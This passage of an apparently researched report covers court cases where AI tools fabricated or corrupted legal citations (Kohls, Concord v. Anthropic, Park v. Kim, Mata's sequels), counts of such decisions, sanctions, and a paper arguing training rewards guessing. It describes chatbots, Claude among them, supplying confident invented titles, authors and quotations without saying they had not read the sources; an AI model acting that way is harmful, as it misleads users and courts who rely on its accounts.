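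The plaintiffs' lawyers questioned parts of this account in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Plaintiffs’ Response Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Keith Ellison’s Motion* (2024). Hancock had written that he could not remember his exact prompts, but they pointed out that he could have checked ChatGPT's log of past conversations. They also asked how he could have edited the text "extensively" without noticing two articles he had never heard of. Both points are fair. Techdirt's writer, who knows and likes Hancock, found the explanation believable but the conduct unacceptable.

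Hancock had cited one of the invented articles for the claim that people are more likely to believe deepfake videos than false text. He offered his own 2021 article as a replacement and said it explains why people may trust misleading video more than words. The lawyers also objected to this source, saying it reports that people detect deception about equally well in text, audio and video, and offers only speculation that deepfakes could have more impact. If the lawyers were right, Hancock was offering to replace a fabricated citation with a real one that did not support his claim. The court never ruled on this objection.

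### Why the judge excluded the whole declaration

Judge Laura Provinzino of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota decided the matter on January 10, 2025, in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs’ Motion*. Because the rules of evidence are looser at such an early stage, she considered each expert's "competence, personal knowledge and credibility" instead of applying the full test for expert testimony. Nobody seriously disputed that Hancock was qualified, but Provinzino wrote that his citation of fake sources "shatters his credibility with this Court".

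Provinzino called Hancock's explanation plausible and did not believe he had cited fake sources on purpose. But courts trust a declaration partly because the person signing it risks punishment for a false statement, and she thought Hancock had broken that trust whether or not his claims were correct. She was particularly troubled that he had not used software to check the references in a sworn statement, as he normally does when he writes for academic journals. She did not object to his using AI for research.

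Ellison had asked permission to file a corrected version, and Provinzino refused to consider it. Her refusal follows from her reasoning, since correcting the references would not have restored her trust in the witness. It was still a severe result for two invented articles that the state had promptly admitted. The harm to Ellison's case was limited, though, because Provinzino accepted the declaration of the other expert, Jevin West, who also covered deepfakes and their effects on public debate.

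She accepted that Ellison's office had not known about the fake citations. But she suggested that a lawyer's reasonable inquiry may now include asking witnesses whether they used AI and how they verified its output.

### How Claude changed a real reference

In *Concord Music v. Anthropic*, music publishers accuse Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, of infringing their copyright in song lyrics. In March 2025, the federal court in San Jose ordered Anthropic to hand over a representative sample of users' prompts and Claude's replies, but the two sides could not agree on its size. Olivia Chen, an Anthropic data scientist, argued in *Declaration of Olivia Chen in Support of Anthropic’s Sampling Proposal* (2025) that 1 million records would be enough.

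Her calculation used a standard formula for very large collections, which can be written as:

n = Z² × (1 − p) / (p × E²)

Here n is the number of records needed, Z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, and p is the expected share of records in which users ask for lyrics. E is the relative margin of error, so an E of 25% means the estimate should fall within 25% of the true share. If p is 0.01% and E is 25%, n is 614,595.

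Because the margin E is squared, halving it quadruples the sample. With the value of p that the court later adopted, 0.006%, a margin of 25% requires about 1 million records, and the 5% margin the publishers wanted requires about 25.6 million. Chen's argument therefore depended heavily on the 25% figure. In paragraph 9 she wrote that peer-reviewed research "extensively supported" it, and cited three sources in a footnote.

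The first was "A Statistician's Guide to Making Sound Inferences from Noisy Data", attributed to Julien Dutant and Julia Staffel and to the journal *The American Statistician*. At a hearing on May 13, the publishers' lawyers said that no such article existed and that the two supposed authors had never worked together. The lawyers asked the court to strike the declaration.

Ivana Dukanovic (2025), a lawyer at Anthropic's law firm, Latham & Watkins, explained the error two days later in *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365*, calling it "an honest citation mistake". A colleague had used Google to find a real article, "Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events", by Owen McGrath and Kevin Burke. Dukanovic gave Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted legal citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link but the wrong title and authors. The colleagues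 who checked the footnote clicked on the link, read the article and corrected the volume and page numbers, but did not notice the wrong title and authors.

They also missed two smaller errors from the same formatting. Claude changed the title of a web page, and it changed the company name "Windward Environmental" to "Lower Windward Environmental". The extra word may have come from the title beside it in the footnote, which begins "Lower Duwamish Waterway".

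In their reply, the publishers objected that Dukanovic could not speak to how Chen had prepared her declaration or whether Chen had used Claude herself (Concord Music, 2025). They also pointed out that McGrath and Burke give a range of 10% to 50%, not a figure of 25%. Dukanovic had correctly argued that 25% falls within that range, but this is a weaker claim than Chen's statement that statisticians widely accept that particular margin.

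On May 23, 2025, Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen ruled in *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC*, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. She called the footnote "a plain and simple AI hallucination", but thought the problem less grave than it had first appeared, because a person had found the article and the link was correct. She quoted Provinzino's criticism of experts who give up their own judgment to AI, but said that this was not such a case. The manual check worried her more, because she could not see how a completely different title had got past a human reader. The lawyers had also failed to certify that the lead trial lawyer had personally verified the content, as the presiding judge's standing order required.

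Van Keulen struck paragraph 9 and noted that the error undermined the credibility of the whole declaration. She set the margin of error at about 11.3%, which meant a sample of 5 million records, five times what Anthropic had offered. Experts for both sides had testified that a margin of 10% to 25% would be statistically valid, so she might have chosen a similar figure even without the false reference.

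*How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* (2025), a review by the law firm Willkie, concludes "The Greater the Error, the Greater the Penalty", which fits these two rulings. The cases also differ in who made the mistake. Hancock introduced the false references, and the state's lawyers filed them without knowing they were false. In *Concord*, the lawyers introduced the error into a declaration that Chen then swore to.

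### Inventing a source and corrupting a real one

| Part of the reference | "Hwang, Zhang and Wang" in *Kohls* | "Dutant and Staffel" in *Concord* |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Belongs to no article | Belongs to no article |
| Journal | Real | Real, and the right one |
| Pages | Belong to unrelated articles | Right, after a person corrected them |
| Link | Dead | Opens the article the lawyers meant |

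A search for the title finds nothing whether the source is invented or real but miscited, which is why the publishers first thought Chen's source was imaginary. Her footnote even looks like the citation to *Holliday*, the invented case in *Mata* whose volume and page belong to the real *Gibbs v. Maxwell House*. But *Gibbs* had nothing to do with Mata's claim, while McGrath and Burke's article was the one the lawyers wanted to cite. To tell an invented source from a miscited one, a reader has to open whatever the link or page number leads to and see whether it fits the claim.

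The Stanford Daily reported in *Stanford misinformation expert admits to ChatGPT ‘hallucinations’ in court statement* that GPT-4o also gave the wrong list of authors for a real study in Hancock's declaration.

A better search for sources would not have prevented the error in *Concord*. Dukanovic's colleague had found the article before anyone used Claude for the citation, and the request to Claude included the link.

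Dukanovic did not say whether Claude opened the link, but the pattern of errors suggests that it did not. The address contains the year 2024 and the digits 00031305, which are the serial number of *The American Statistician*. Claude could have worked out the journal and the year from these, and it got both right. The address does not contain the title or authors, which Claude got wrong, or the volume and page numbers, which the lawyers had to correct. A model that had only the address and filled in the rest from its parameters would make just these mistakes.

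If Claude did not open the page, giving it the text would probably have prevented the error, so lack of access was part of the cause. But Claude could also have replied that it had not read the article and could not supply the title, and it wrote a complete reference instead. If Claude did open the page, it replaced a title and two names that were in its input, so lack of access does not explain the error.

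### Reliability without a false reference

An expert's use of AI can make evidence unreliable even when every reference is sound. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), New York judge Jonathan Schopf heard from Charles Ranson, an expert who had estimated what a family trust lost by keeping a house in the Bahamas. Ranson had cross-checked his figures with Microsoft's chatbot Copilot, but he could not recall what he had typed, name the sources Copilot had used or explain how it worked.

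Schopf asked Copilot on three court computers what $250,000 in the same index fund would have grown to by January 2021. The answers ranged from about $948,000 to $951,000. They differed by only about 0.3%, but the same calculation should have given the same result each time. Schopf had already rejected Ranson's calculations for other reasons, including a starting date more than three years too early, so the use of Copilot did not decide the case. He still held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before they introduce it.

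*Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, argues that no special rule was needed because experts already have to show how they reached their conclusions. An expert who used a spreadsheet would probably have to hand it over, and the same goes for chatbot prompts. By that standard, Hancock's chat log was also part of how he reached his conclusions.

Once a case has moved beyond the preliminary stage, a party can lose it entirely because of an unreliable expert. Mealey's *Judge Excludes Expert After AI Errors, Grants Summary Judgment* (2026) describes *LeDoux v. Outliers*, in which a nurse claimed that the Army had court-martialled her after she took allegedly tainted supplements. Her lawyer eventually admitted helping to prepare the expert reports and said that two AI tools had generated the false citations, according to NWSidebar's *Federal Court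 Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026). The experts had apparently not checked them.

In August 2026, the federal court in Tacoma excluded one expert's report under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which requires expert testimony to be reliable. The judge used Provinzino's phrase about shattered credibility. Without the report, the nurse lacked enough evidence to go to trial, so the court permanently dismissed her claims.

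## From isolated cases to the wave of 2025

*Mata* was widely reported in 2023. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) recalled hoping that the story would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake, and called that hope naive. By late May 2025, courts in 12 countries had issued 116 decisions about invented material, 20 of them that month.

### The first repeats

One early case can't count against that hope, because it came before the news about *Mata*. In April 2023, Zachariah Crabill, a new lawyer in Colorado Springs, took on a client who wanted a court judgment set aside. He had never drafted a motion to do this. According to *A lawyer fired after citing ChatGPT-generated fake cases is sticking with AI* (Mollman, 2023), ChatGPT helped him write it in minutes and saved him hours of work, but he did not read the cases it supplied.

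*People v. Zachariah C. Crabill* (2023), the official summary from Colorado's Presiding Disciplinary Judge, records that Crabill discovered before the hearing that the cases he had cited were wrong or fictitious, and did not tell the court. The Denver Gazette published a text message in which he told his paralegal that "all of my case cites from ChatGPT are garbage". When the judge questioned the cases on May 5, Crabill blamed a legal intern. Six days later, he admitted using ChatGPT.

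Colorado suspended Crabill for a year and a day, with 90 days to serve and the rest waived if he completed two years of probation. That is much heavier than the $5,000 penalty in *Mata*. Crabill knew the cases were bad when he spoke to the judge, whereas Judge Castel had to infer what Schwartz knew in *Mata*.

*Park v. Kim* is better evidence that publicity did not prevent fabricated citations. In that appeal, the Second Circuit held that lawyers must read the cases they cite. Attorney Jae Lee filed her brief on September 9, 2023, eleven weeks after Castel's order and in the same federal circuit. It cited only two decisions, one of which did not exist. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Second Circuit Refers Lawyer for Disciplinary Proceedings Based on AI-Hallucinated Case* reproduces her explanation. Lee wanted a case showing that an injured worker with no earnings record should be treated as earning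 the minimum wage. She thought the point uncontroversial but found nothing after a long search. She then asked ChatGPT, which had once helped her find sources for an antique furniture key.

Lee's failed search suggested that no court had said what she wanted, or at least that she should argue the point without a precedent. ChatGPT's answer kept her from seeing this. The judges referred her to the court's disciplinary panel and told her to give her client a copy of the decision.

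The other repeat involved Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, who was on supervised release after a prison sentence. In November 2023 his lawyer, David Schwartz (not the Schwartz in *Mata*), asked the court to end the supervision early, citing three appeals decisions that did not exist. Furman (2024), in *United States of America v. Michael Cohen*, traced them to Google Bard, a chatbot that Cohen had taken for "a super-charged search engine".

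Cohen had no access to Westlaw and trusted his lawyer to check the cases he sent. The lawyer thought the cases came from Danya Perry, a respected trial lawyer who had commented on an early draft, so he did not check them either. The prosecutors opposed the motion without noticing the fabricated citations. Perry, who joined the case later, told the court that she could not verify them.

Because Furman, a judge in the same court as Castel, had raised the question of sanctions himself, he needed to find bad faith to impose them. He found Cohen's lawyer negligent, "perhaps even grossly negligent", but believed his account and imposed no penalty. The lawyer had never defended the cases after anyone challenged them. Courthouse News quotes Furman expressing surprise that Cohen still thought Bard was a search engine after so much press coverage. But Furman had no basis to doubt it, since it would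 have been irrational for Cohen to give his own lawyer cases he knew were fake.

### Counting the decisions

Volokh called *Park* the thirteenth such case he had seen in a year. Nobody kept a systematic count until April 2025, when Damien Charlotin began a public database. Charlotin, who teaches law and data analysis at the business school HEC Paris, had found hardly any figures on hallucinations in court while preparing to discuss the limits of language models. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction.

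Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* counts court decisions, not filings or citations. A decision qualifies if the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, although Charlotin makes some exceptions that he calls "a judgment call on my part". *Mata* is therefore a single entry, with ten fabricated cases listed under it. Earlier entries include an April 2023 decision in which Brazil's electoral court fined a lawyer 2,604 reais over a submission that included a fable co-written with ChatGPT, and a May decision in which an appeals court in Western Australia found that a man without a lawyer had cited fictitious authorities.

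The database showed 36 decisions for all of 2024. At the end of 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712, about 90% of them (roughly 640) from that year. Charlotin was adding two or three cases a day in September and five or six by December. In between, 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* reported more than 410. The total then tripled in ten months.

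| Date of the count | Decisions worldwide | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| May 25, 2025 | 116 | Willison |
| September 30, 2025 | more than 410 | 404 Media |
| December 29, 2025 | 712 | Bloomberg Government |
| Late January 2026 | 912 | Charlotin |
| May 17, 2026 | 1,455 | Charlotin |
| October 19, 2026 | 2,203 | Demir |
| November 23, 2026 | 2,334 | Robert |

Of the 2,203 decisions in October 2026, 1,264 dated from 2026.

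#### What the count leaves out

A false citation enters the database only if someone notices it, a judge writes about it and Charlotin hears of the decision. Readers can easily miss one, as the prosecutors in Cohen's case did. A judge may also disregard a false citation without comment, or the parties may settle before the judge rules.

State courts are probably the largest gap. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, points out that the vast majority of American cases are in state courts, while federal records are collected in one place. Yet when UNC Law Library broke down the database's 1,058 American cases in June 2026, about 720 were federal and only about 340 came from the states. This is more likely because state court decisions are harder to find than because people in state courts use chatbots so much more carefully.

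Other collections give totals similar in scale. By that same month, LexisNexis had attached its warning about invented citations to 889 decisions and Westlaw to 797. Liu and colleagues counted filings instead and found more than 1,000, with the number rising every year.

The documented cases are few compared with the number of lawsuits. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) acknowledges that the 719 cases known at the time might be "just a drop in the ocean" of American litigation. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, a page by the legal software company Clio, calculates a rate of one documented case for every 41,000 American cases filed since January 2023. But many lawsuits end without anyone filing a brief that cites precedent, so the rate among briefs must be higher. Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things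 considered."

#### What may inflate the trend

Some of the growth comes from people looking harder. Charlotin started his database in spring 2025, so he has followed later decisions as they appeared but had to go back and search for those from 2023 and 2024. As the database became well known, readers began sending him cases, and many entries now credit a volunteer. Opposing lawyers also have more reason to check citations, because courts have begun ordering reimbursement for the time they spend exposing false ones.

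The entries require a lot of judgment. In a snapshot from late January 2026, Charlotin had marked AI use as "implied" in 44 of the 50 most recent entries and could name a chatbot in only two. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, the court had not established whether the brief contained hallucinations, but a checking program Charlotin developed had flagged at least two. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a lawyer had copied a nonexistent case from Bloomberg Law, and the judge refused to impose sanctions. Neither entry is unreasonable, but a stricter compiler might have left both out.

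Better detection is unlikely to account for most of the rise from 36 decisions in 2024 to about 640 in 2025. If it accounted for all of it, courts and Charlotin would have missed some 94% of comparable cases in 2024, and he would have missed them again when he went back to look. The number of fabricated citations reaching judges almost certainly grew a great deal in 2025, but the size of the increase cannot be determined from these figures.

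The apparent decline in 2026 calls for similar caution. Robert gives 462 decisions for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to November 23. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. That may be right, but counts for recent quarters are always incomplete. These figures total 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions in the database from before 2026. At the end of December 2025 it held only 712, so Charlotin must have added more than 200 older decisions during 2026. Similar late additions could erase much of the fall between the first quarter and the third.

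Decisions also come weeks or months after the filings they discuss, so a judge in 2026 may be reviewing the output of a 2025 model. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, invented 6.57% of its citations on about 100 legal drafting tasks, a significantly higher rate than the better GPT-4o models. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, so readers have more to check even if the error rate stays the same.

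### Who files them

Most of the people in the database had no lawyer. In the United States, their share was 58% in October 2025 and about 60% in June 2026. In October 2026, the legal software company Vaquill counted 587 American entries that named a lawyer, out of 1,492, which again leaves about 60% for everyone else. Courts are usually lenient with self-represented litigants. In the January snapshot, 28 of the 50 latest entries concerned them, and 16 of those 28 ended with a warning.

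For *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, downloaded the American entries on October 9, 2025 and kept those that involved a lawyer, paralegal or federal defender. After she removed a duplicate and two misclassified entries, 114 cases remained, decided between June 2023 and October 7, 2025. She excluded 160 cases with self-represented litigants, as well as those involving expert witnesses, such as *Concord v. Anthropic*. She then read the orders to see which side was at fault and looked up the size of each firm.

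| Size of practice | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50.4% |
| 2 to 25 lawyers | 51 | 39.5% |
| 26 to 100 | 4 | 3.1% |
| 101 to 700 | 5 | 3.9% |
| More than 1,000 | 2 | 1.6% |
| Government | 2 | 1.6% |

The total is 129 because some cases involved more than one firm. Pfefferkorn sometimes had to guess that a lawyer worked alone, for example from a firm name such as "Law Office of Jane Smith".

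The table doesn't establish that small firms are more careless, because it doesn't include their share of all court filings. That share may be large, since Pfefferkorn describes the American profession as dominated by small firms. Small firms also have fewer people to check a brief and less money for databases, as Levidow, Levidow & Oberman did in *Mata*, and large firms may catch more errors before filing. Any of these differences would produce a similar table.

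The plaintiff's lawyers were at fault in 56% of the cases and the defendant's in 31%. Five lawyers appeared more than once, and one family lawyer had four cases in one month, so even a personal warning from a judge did not always prevent a repeat. The sample included no prosecutors, but by January 2026 the database included one, in California.

Only 34 of the 114 decisions named the AI tool. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of them, Westlaw's AI products in six, Claude in five, Microsoft's Copilot in four, and Google's Gemini and the LexisNexis tools in three each. These counts are a poor guide to which product fabricates the most citations, because ChatGPT has far more users than the others and 70% of the decisions name no tool. But the nine mentions of Westlaw and LexisNexis do show that lawyers who used products backed by real case law also had to answer to judges.

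### Penalties in 2025

These cases of 2025 differ in who used the AI and in which check was missing. They are in the order of the decision.

| Case | AI tool | What was false | Missing check | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, Wyoming, February | A law firm's in-house program | 8 of 9 cases cited | The drafter looked up no cases; two other lawyers signed without reading the motion | $5,000 in fines; drafter removed from the case |
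| *Mid Central v. HoosierVac*, Indiana, May | Not named | Invented cases in three briefs | The lawyer did not look up the cases | $6,000 |
| *Lacey v. State Farm*, California, May | CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Gemini | About 9 of 27 citations | Neither of two firms checked the outline | $31,100 |
| *Ayinde v. Haringey*, England, June | Never established | 5 cases | The barrister had read none of them | £2,000 each from barrister and law centre; referral to regulators |
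| *Johnson v. Dunn*, Alabama, July | ChatGPT | 5 citations in two motions | A partner added citations without verifying them | Reprimand, removal from the case, referral to the state bar |
| *Noland v. Land of the Free*, California, September | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok | 21 of 23 quotations in the opening brief | The lawyer did not compare them with the decisions | $10,000 |

*Wadsworth*, a suit over a hoverboard fire, involved Morgan & Morgan, one of the two firms in Pfefferkorn's sample with more than 1,000 lawyers. One of its lawyers asked the firm's own AI program to add Wyoming case law to a draft. 404 Media's *Lawyers Caught Citing AI-Hallucinated Cases Call It a 'Cautionary Tale'* reports that the lawyers admitted the error after Judge Kelly Rankin ordered them to explain it. Rankin took into account that they had also withdrawn the motions and paid the other side's costs.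 He fined the drafter $3,000 and the two lawyers who signed the filing without reading it $1,000 each.

In *HoosierVac*, the lawyer said he had used AI to draft agreements before and did not know that it could invent cases. A magistrate judge recommended a $15,000 fine, $5,000 for each of three briefs. The district judge fined him $6,000.

*Lacey* came closest to misleading a court. A lawyer at the firm Ellis George used the three tools to make an outline and sent it to K&L Gates, the other large firm in Pfefferkorn's sample, whose lawyers worked it into a brief. Those lawyers did not know that AI had produced the research, and nobody at either firm checked it. The brief went to Michael Wilner, a retired judge handling part of the case as special master. When he asked about two citations he could not find, the lawyers sent a corrected version that still contained invented material. Wilner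 wrote that the authorities had persuaded him, or at least interested him, until he looked them up. He called this "scary". The law professor Christina Frohock repeated the word in an interview with Cronkite News (2025), warning that an invented case could end up in a court order and affect the result of a dispute.

CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision are Thomson Reuters research products with access to real case law, while Gemini is a general-purpose chatbot. We can't tell from the order in *Lacey* which of them produced the false citations, so we don't know whether retrieval failed or the lawyer copied from Gemini.

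*Ayinde* began as a homeless man's claim against a London council. His barrister cited five nonexistent cases and denied using AI to write the document. Two senior judges, Victoria Sharp and Jeremy Johnson, concluded that she had either invented the cases deliberately or used AI and denied it. They decided that the threshold for contempt of court was met but did not start proceedings. In a second claim they heard at the same time, 18 of 45 cited cases did not exist. The client had done the research and his solicitor had relied on it, as in Cohen's case.

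In *Johnson v. Dunn*, lawyers from Butler Snow were defending a former head of Alabama's prisons. Judge Anna Manasco decided that a fine would not be enough. She reasoned that if fines and embarrassment worked, there would not be so many earlier cases to cite. She publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and ordered them to send her decision to their other clients and to the judges in their other pending cases.

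*Noland* is different because the lawyer had written the first drafts himself. He gave them to ChatGPT to improve the writing, and it added invented quotations, which it attributed to real courts. Most of the cited cases existed, so looking up the case names would have missed most of the problem.

Fines rose over the year. In April, according to Bloomberg Government, a magistrate judge in New York put the usual range at $1,500 to $5,000. In December, a federal court in Oregon ordered a lawyer who had not been "adequately forthcoming, candid, or apologetic" to pay $15,500. The largest sums were for the other side's legal fees, as in Illinois, where a firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500. Judges had also become less willing to believe that a lawyer did not know AI could invent cases.

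The New York judge complained instead about having to research how other courts punish the misuse of AI when he should have been settling a routine point of procedure.

### Judges' own orders

In July 2025, two federal judges withdrew orders that contained AI errors. Julien Neals of New Jersey had refused to dismiss a shareholders' suit against the drug company CorMedix. The company's lawyers pointed out that his opinion attributed invented quotations to real decisions and misstated the outcomes of some of those cases. Henry Wingate of Mississippi had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. His order named parties who were not in the case and quoted words that were not in the law.

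Both judges explained themselves in October to Charles Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee. A law student interning for Neals had used ChatGPT, against the judge's policy. One of Wingate's clerks had used Perplexity, an AI search engine. In both cases, the draft went onto the public docket before the usual review. A judge who signs an assistant's draft without checking its citations has made the same mistake as LoDuca. Neither judge faced a fine, though, and a party misled by a court has no opponent from whom to seek costs.

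In a Georgia state case, a trial judge's order relied on apparently invented cases from a lawyer's papers, and an appeals court threw the order out, according to Belanger (2025) in *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*. The trial judge's order seems to be the first known ruling in favour of a party who had used such citations. The error came to light only because the losing side appealed.

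### Why the warnings failed

When a judge orders lawyers to explain a false citation, they usually have to do so in writing. In 2025, 404 Media collected these explanations from dozens of court files. The explanations are not neutral evidence, because the lawyers were trying to avoid punishment and had good reason to mention an illness, a bereavement or a broken internet connection. But many also admitted skipping a specific step, even though admitting it did not help their defence.

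Some lawyers still said they had not known that AI invents cases, including the lawyer in *Noland* in September 2025, more than two years after *Mata*. Pfefferkorn suspects that some lawyers don't read news about such cases until their own is reported. Others knew about the risk but still did not check the document they were working on.

Lack of time was a common reason. An Indiana lawyer with a full schedule and three days to write a brief gave the job to a paralegal and filed the draft without reviewing it carefully. A South Carolina lawyer admitted to "haste and a naïve understanding of the technology" after Copilot supplied fake cases. Crabill had turned to AI for his 2023 motion for the same reason. Checking every case by hand uses up some of the time a chatbot saves, and lawyers who turn to AI because of a deadline have the least time to do it.

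The most common excuse was that somebody else had written the document. A Florida lawyer handling an appeal without pay lacked appellate experience, so he hired a freelance paralegal at his own expense and did not look up the authorities in the draft. A Hawaii lawyer paid a colleague by the day to write a brief and received a $100 sanction. In Texas, a law clerk used AI without telling the lawyer, who did not use AI himself and still dictated his letters. A warning about chatbots does little for people who don't believe they are using one. The lawyers at K&L Gates and the lawyer in Cohen's case were in that position.

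Lawyers routinely signed colleagues' work long before AI, and doing so was fairly safe. An assistant might misread a case or copy the wrong page number, but would hardly ever make up a decision. So a supervisor could read a draft for its argument and style, as LoDuca read Schwartz's for "flow", and reasonably assume that the cases existed. That assumption is no longer safe because AI tools can invent cases, but lawyers still review drafts this way.

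Other lawyers did check their filings with a second AI tool. The lawyer in *Noland* ran his ChatGPT-edited briefs through Claude, Gemini and Grok to look for errors. Unless the second chatbot looks up the cases, this check has the same weakness as Schwartz's question to ChatGPT. In Louisiana, a lawyer said she had "mistakenly verified" citations with Westlaw Precision when she should have used Westlaw's ordinary database. She could not produce the search history, so it is unclear what results the tool returned.

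After twenty years of using Westlaw, a lawyer in Washington, D.C. began relying on an AI product from LexisNexis and ignored its advice to double-check citations. He then ran his brief through two writing aids, Grammarly and ProWritingAid, at one point to change square brackets to round ones. He told the court that he did not know quotations had been added and that he had spent a day with IT staff trying to find out how.

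Belanger (2025), in *You won’t believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted*, reviewed 23 cases that ended in sanctions and found that judges repeatedly said the simplest way to a lighter penalty was to admit using AI. Yet one New York lawyer admitted using Copilot for research but also blamed malware for changing the cases in his filing. A lawyer in Hawaii told 404 Media that nearly every lawyer uses AI to some degree and that it is a problem only for those who get caught.

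## The argument that training rewards guessing, 2025 to 2026

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed case that training rewards guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, released in September 2025, they argue that models guess because developers score them like students in an exam that gives no marks for a blank. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which trains chatbots, and the other, Santosh Vempala, worked at Georgia Tech. They published a revised version with new experiments, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature* in April 2026.

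The 2025 paper opens with a test in which the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

The argument has two parts. Pretraining produces a model that invents facts it has not learned. Post-training could then teach the model to write "I don't know" instead, but developers judge models mainly by tests on which that answer earns nothing. The argument therefore draws on both hypotheses about invented citations, that they result from missing information and that they result from rewards.

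Kalai and Vempala proved a first version of the pretraining part of the argument in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and mentioned the $5,000 penalty for invented cases as an example of the harm hallucinations cause.

### Why producing true text is harder than recognising it

Kalai and colleagues start with a task they call Is-It-Valid, which looks easier than writing. A classifier has to label each statement in a set as valid or as an error. Half of the statements are true and come from the training text, and the other half are picked at random from all the plausible false statements.

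Any language model can do this job, because it assigns a probability to every piece of text. The researchers label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a cut-off, and an error otherwise. The cut-off is 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. They then prove that, for any pretrained model,

generation error ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Generation error is the probability that the model writes something false, |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ (delta) measures how badly calibrated the model is. The last two terms are corrections that are usually small for the facts at issue here.

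The factor of two comes from the two ways the classifier can go wrong:

- It can pass a false statement. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the pile, because the false ones share half of it equally. But the model must have given this one a probability above 1/|E|, so it writes the statement at least twice as often as the statement turns up in the pile.
- It can reject a true statement. True statements fill only half the pile, so the rejected ones are twice as common in real text as in the pile. A calibrated model puts about the same share of its own output below the cut-off as real text has there. True statements can take up only a little of that share, at most |V|/|E|, because the model gives each of them so low a probability. The rest of the share has to be false.

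Page numbers illustrate the bound. Suppose a model knows which volume contains a decision but has no idea which of 1,500 pages it begins on. It gives each page a probability of 1/1,500, just below the cut-off of 1/1,499, so the classifier labels every page an error. The classifier is right about the false half of the pile and wrong about the true half, a misclassification rate of 50%. The bound is therefore twice 50%, minus 1/1,499, or 99.93%. The model would name the wrong page 1,499 times out of 1,500, which is also 99.93%.

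The calibration term is a weaker measure than the usual match between confidence and accuracy. It compares the share of the model's output that lies above the cut-off with the share of real text that does. Pretraining tends to make the two shares equal. If they differed, multiplying all the probabilities above the cut-off by some constant would improve the model's predictions, so training would not have reached its optimum. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where its confidence matched its accuracy closely after pretraining and less closely after post-training.

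The proof depends on calibration, but not on falsehoods in the training text or on the model writing one word at a time. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors, but it predicts text very badly. The researchers therefore describe hallucination as inevitable only for base models, which have been through only pretraining.

### Facts that appear only once

The bound is useful only if the misclassification rate is roughly known. For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues estimate this rate from the singleton rate, the fraction of training examples containing a fact that appears exactly once in the training data.

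The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who wanted to estimate how much of a population a sample had missed. If a fifth of the items in a large sample turned up only once, then roughly a fifth of the next items will probably be new. A model meets the same problem when someone asks it about facts. The singleton rate in its training text estimates how often the question will concern a fact it has never seen, and a calibrated base model that has to guess among many possible answers will nearly always guess wrong. With 99% probability,

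generation error ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question. If 20% of birthdays in the training text appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It should rarely miss a country's capital, which appears many times.

The bound could not be much higher. The researchers describe a calibrated model that memorises every fact it has seen, abstains as often as real text does and otherwise picks among the possible answers with equal probability. Its error rate exceeds the singleton rate by at most 13/√N.

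#### An illustration with citations

These numbers are invented to show how the formula works. Suppose a model's training text contains 100 million mentions of case citations, and 20% of them are the only mention of their case. A wrong citation can combine any volume with any page, so |E| is huge and 2/|E| is close to zero. The natural logarithm of 100 million is about 18.4, which makes the sample-size term (35 + 110.5)/10,000, or about 1.5 percentage points. The bound is about 18.5% before subtracting δ.

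With one million mentions, the same term is (35 + 82.9)/1,000, or 11.8 points, and the bound falls to about 8.2%. Below roughly 300,000 mentions, the bound is zero. The theorem guarantees less when the sample is small, but a model with less training text would not necessarily invent less.

Case law also departs from the theorem's assumptions in several ways:

- **Random answers.** The theorem treats each correct answer as a random draw, independent of all the others. The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* relies on this. Since the training text reveals nothing about an unseen answer, one can imagine the answer being drawn after training has finished. Citations are only partly random in this sense, because a model can narrow down the volume from the year but not the page.
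- **One wording.** Each fact is supposed to have a single written form, whereas *Brown v. Board of Education* has at least two reporter citations.
- **Clean text.** The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors. Since 2023, court opinions and news reports have reprinted many fabricated citations, usually with a warning that they are false.
- **Ordinary questions.** The questions are supposed to resemble those in the training text. Schwartz asked for decisions that no court had issued, so any case ChatGPT named in support would have been wrong, whatever the singleton rate.

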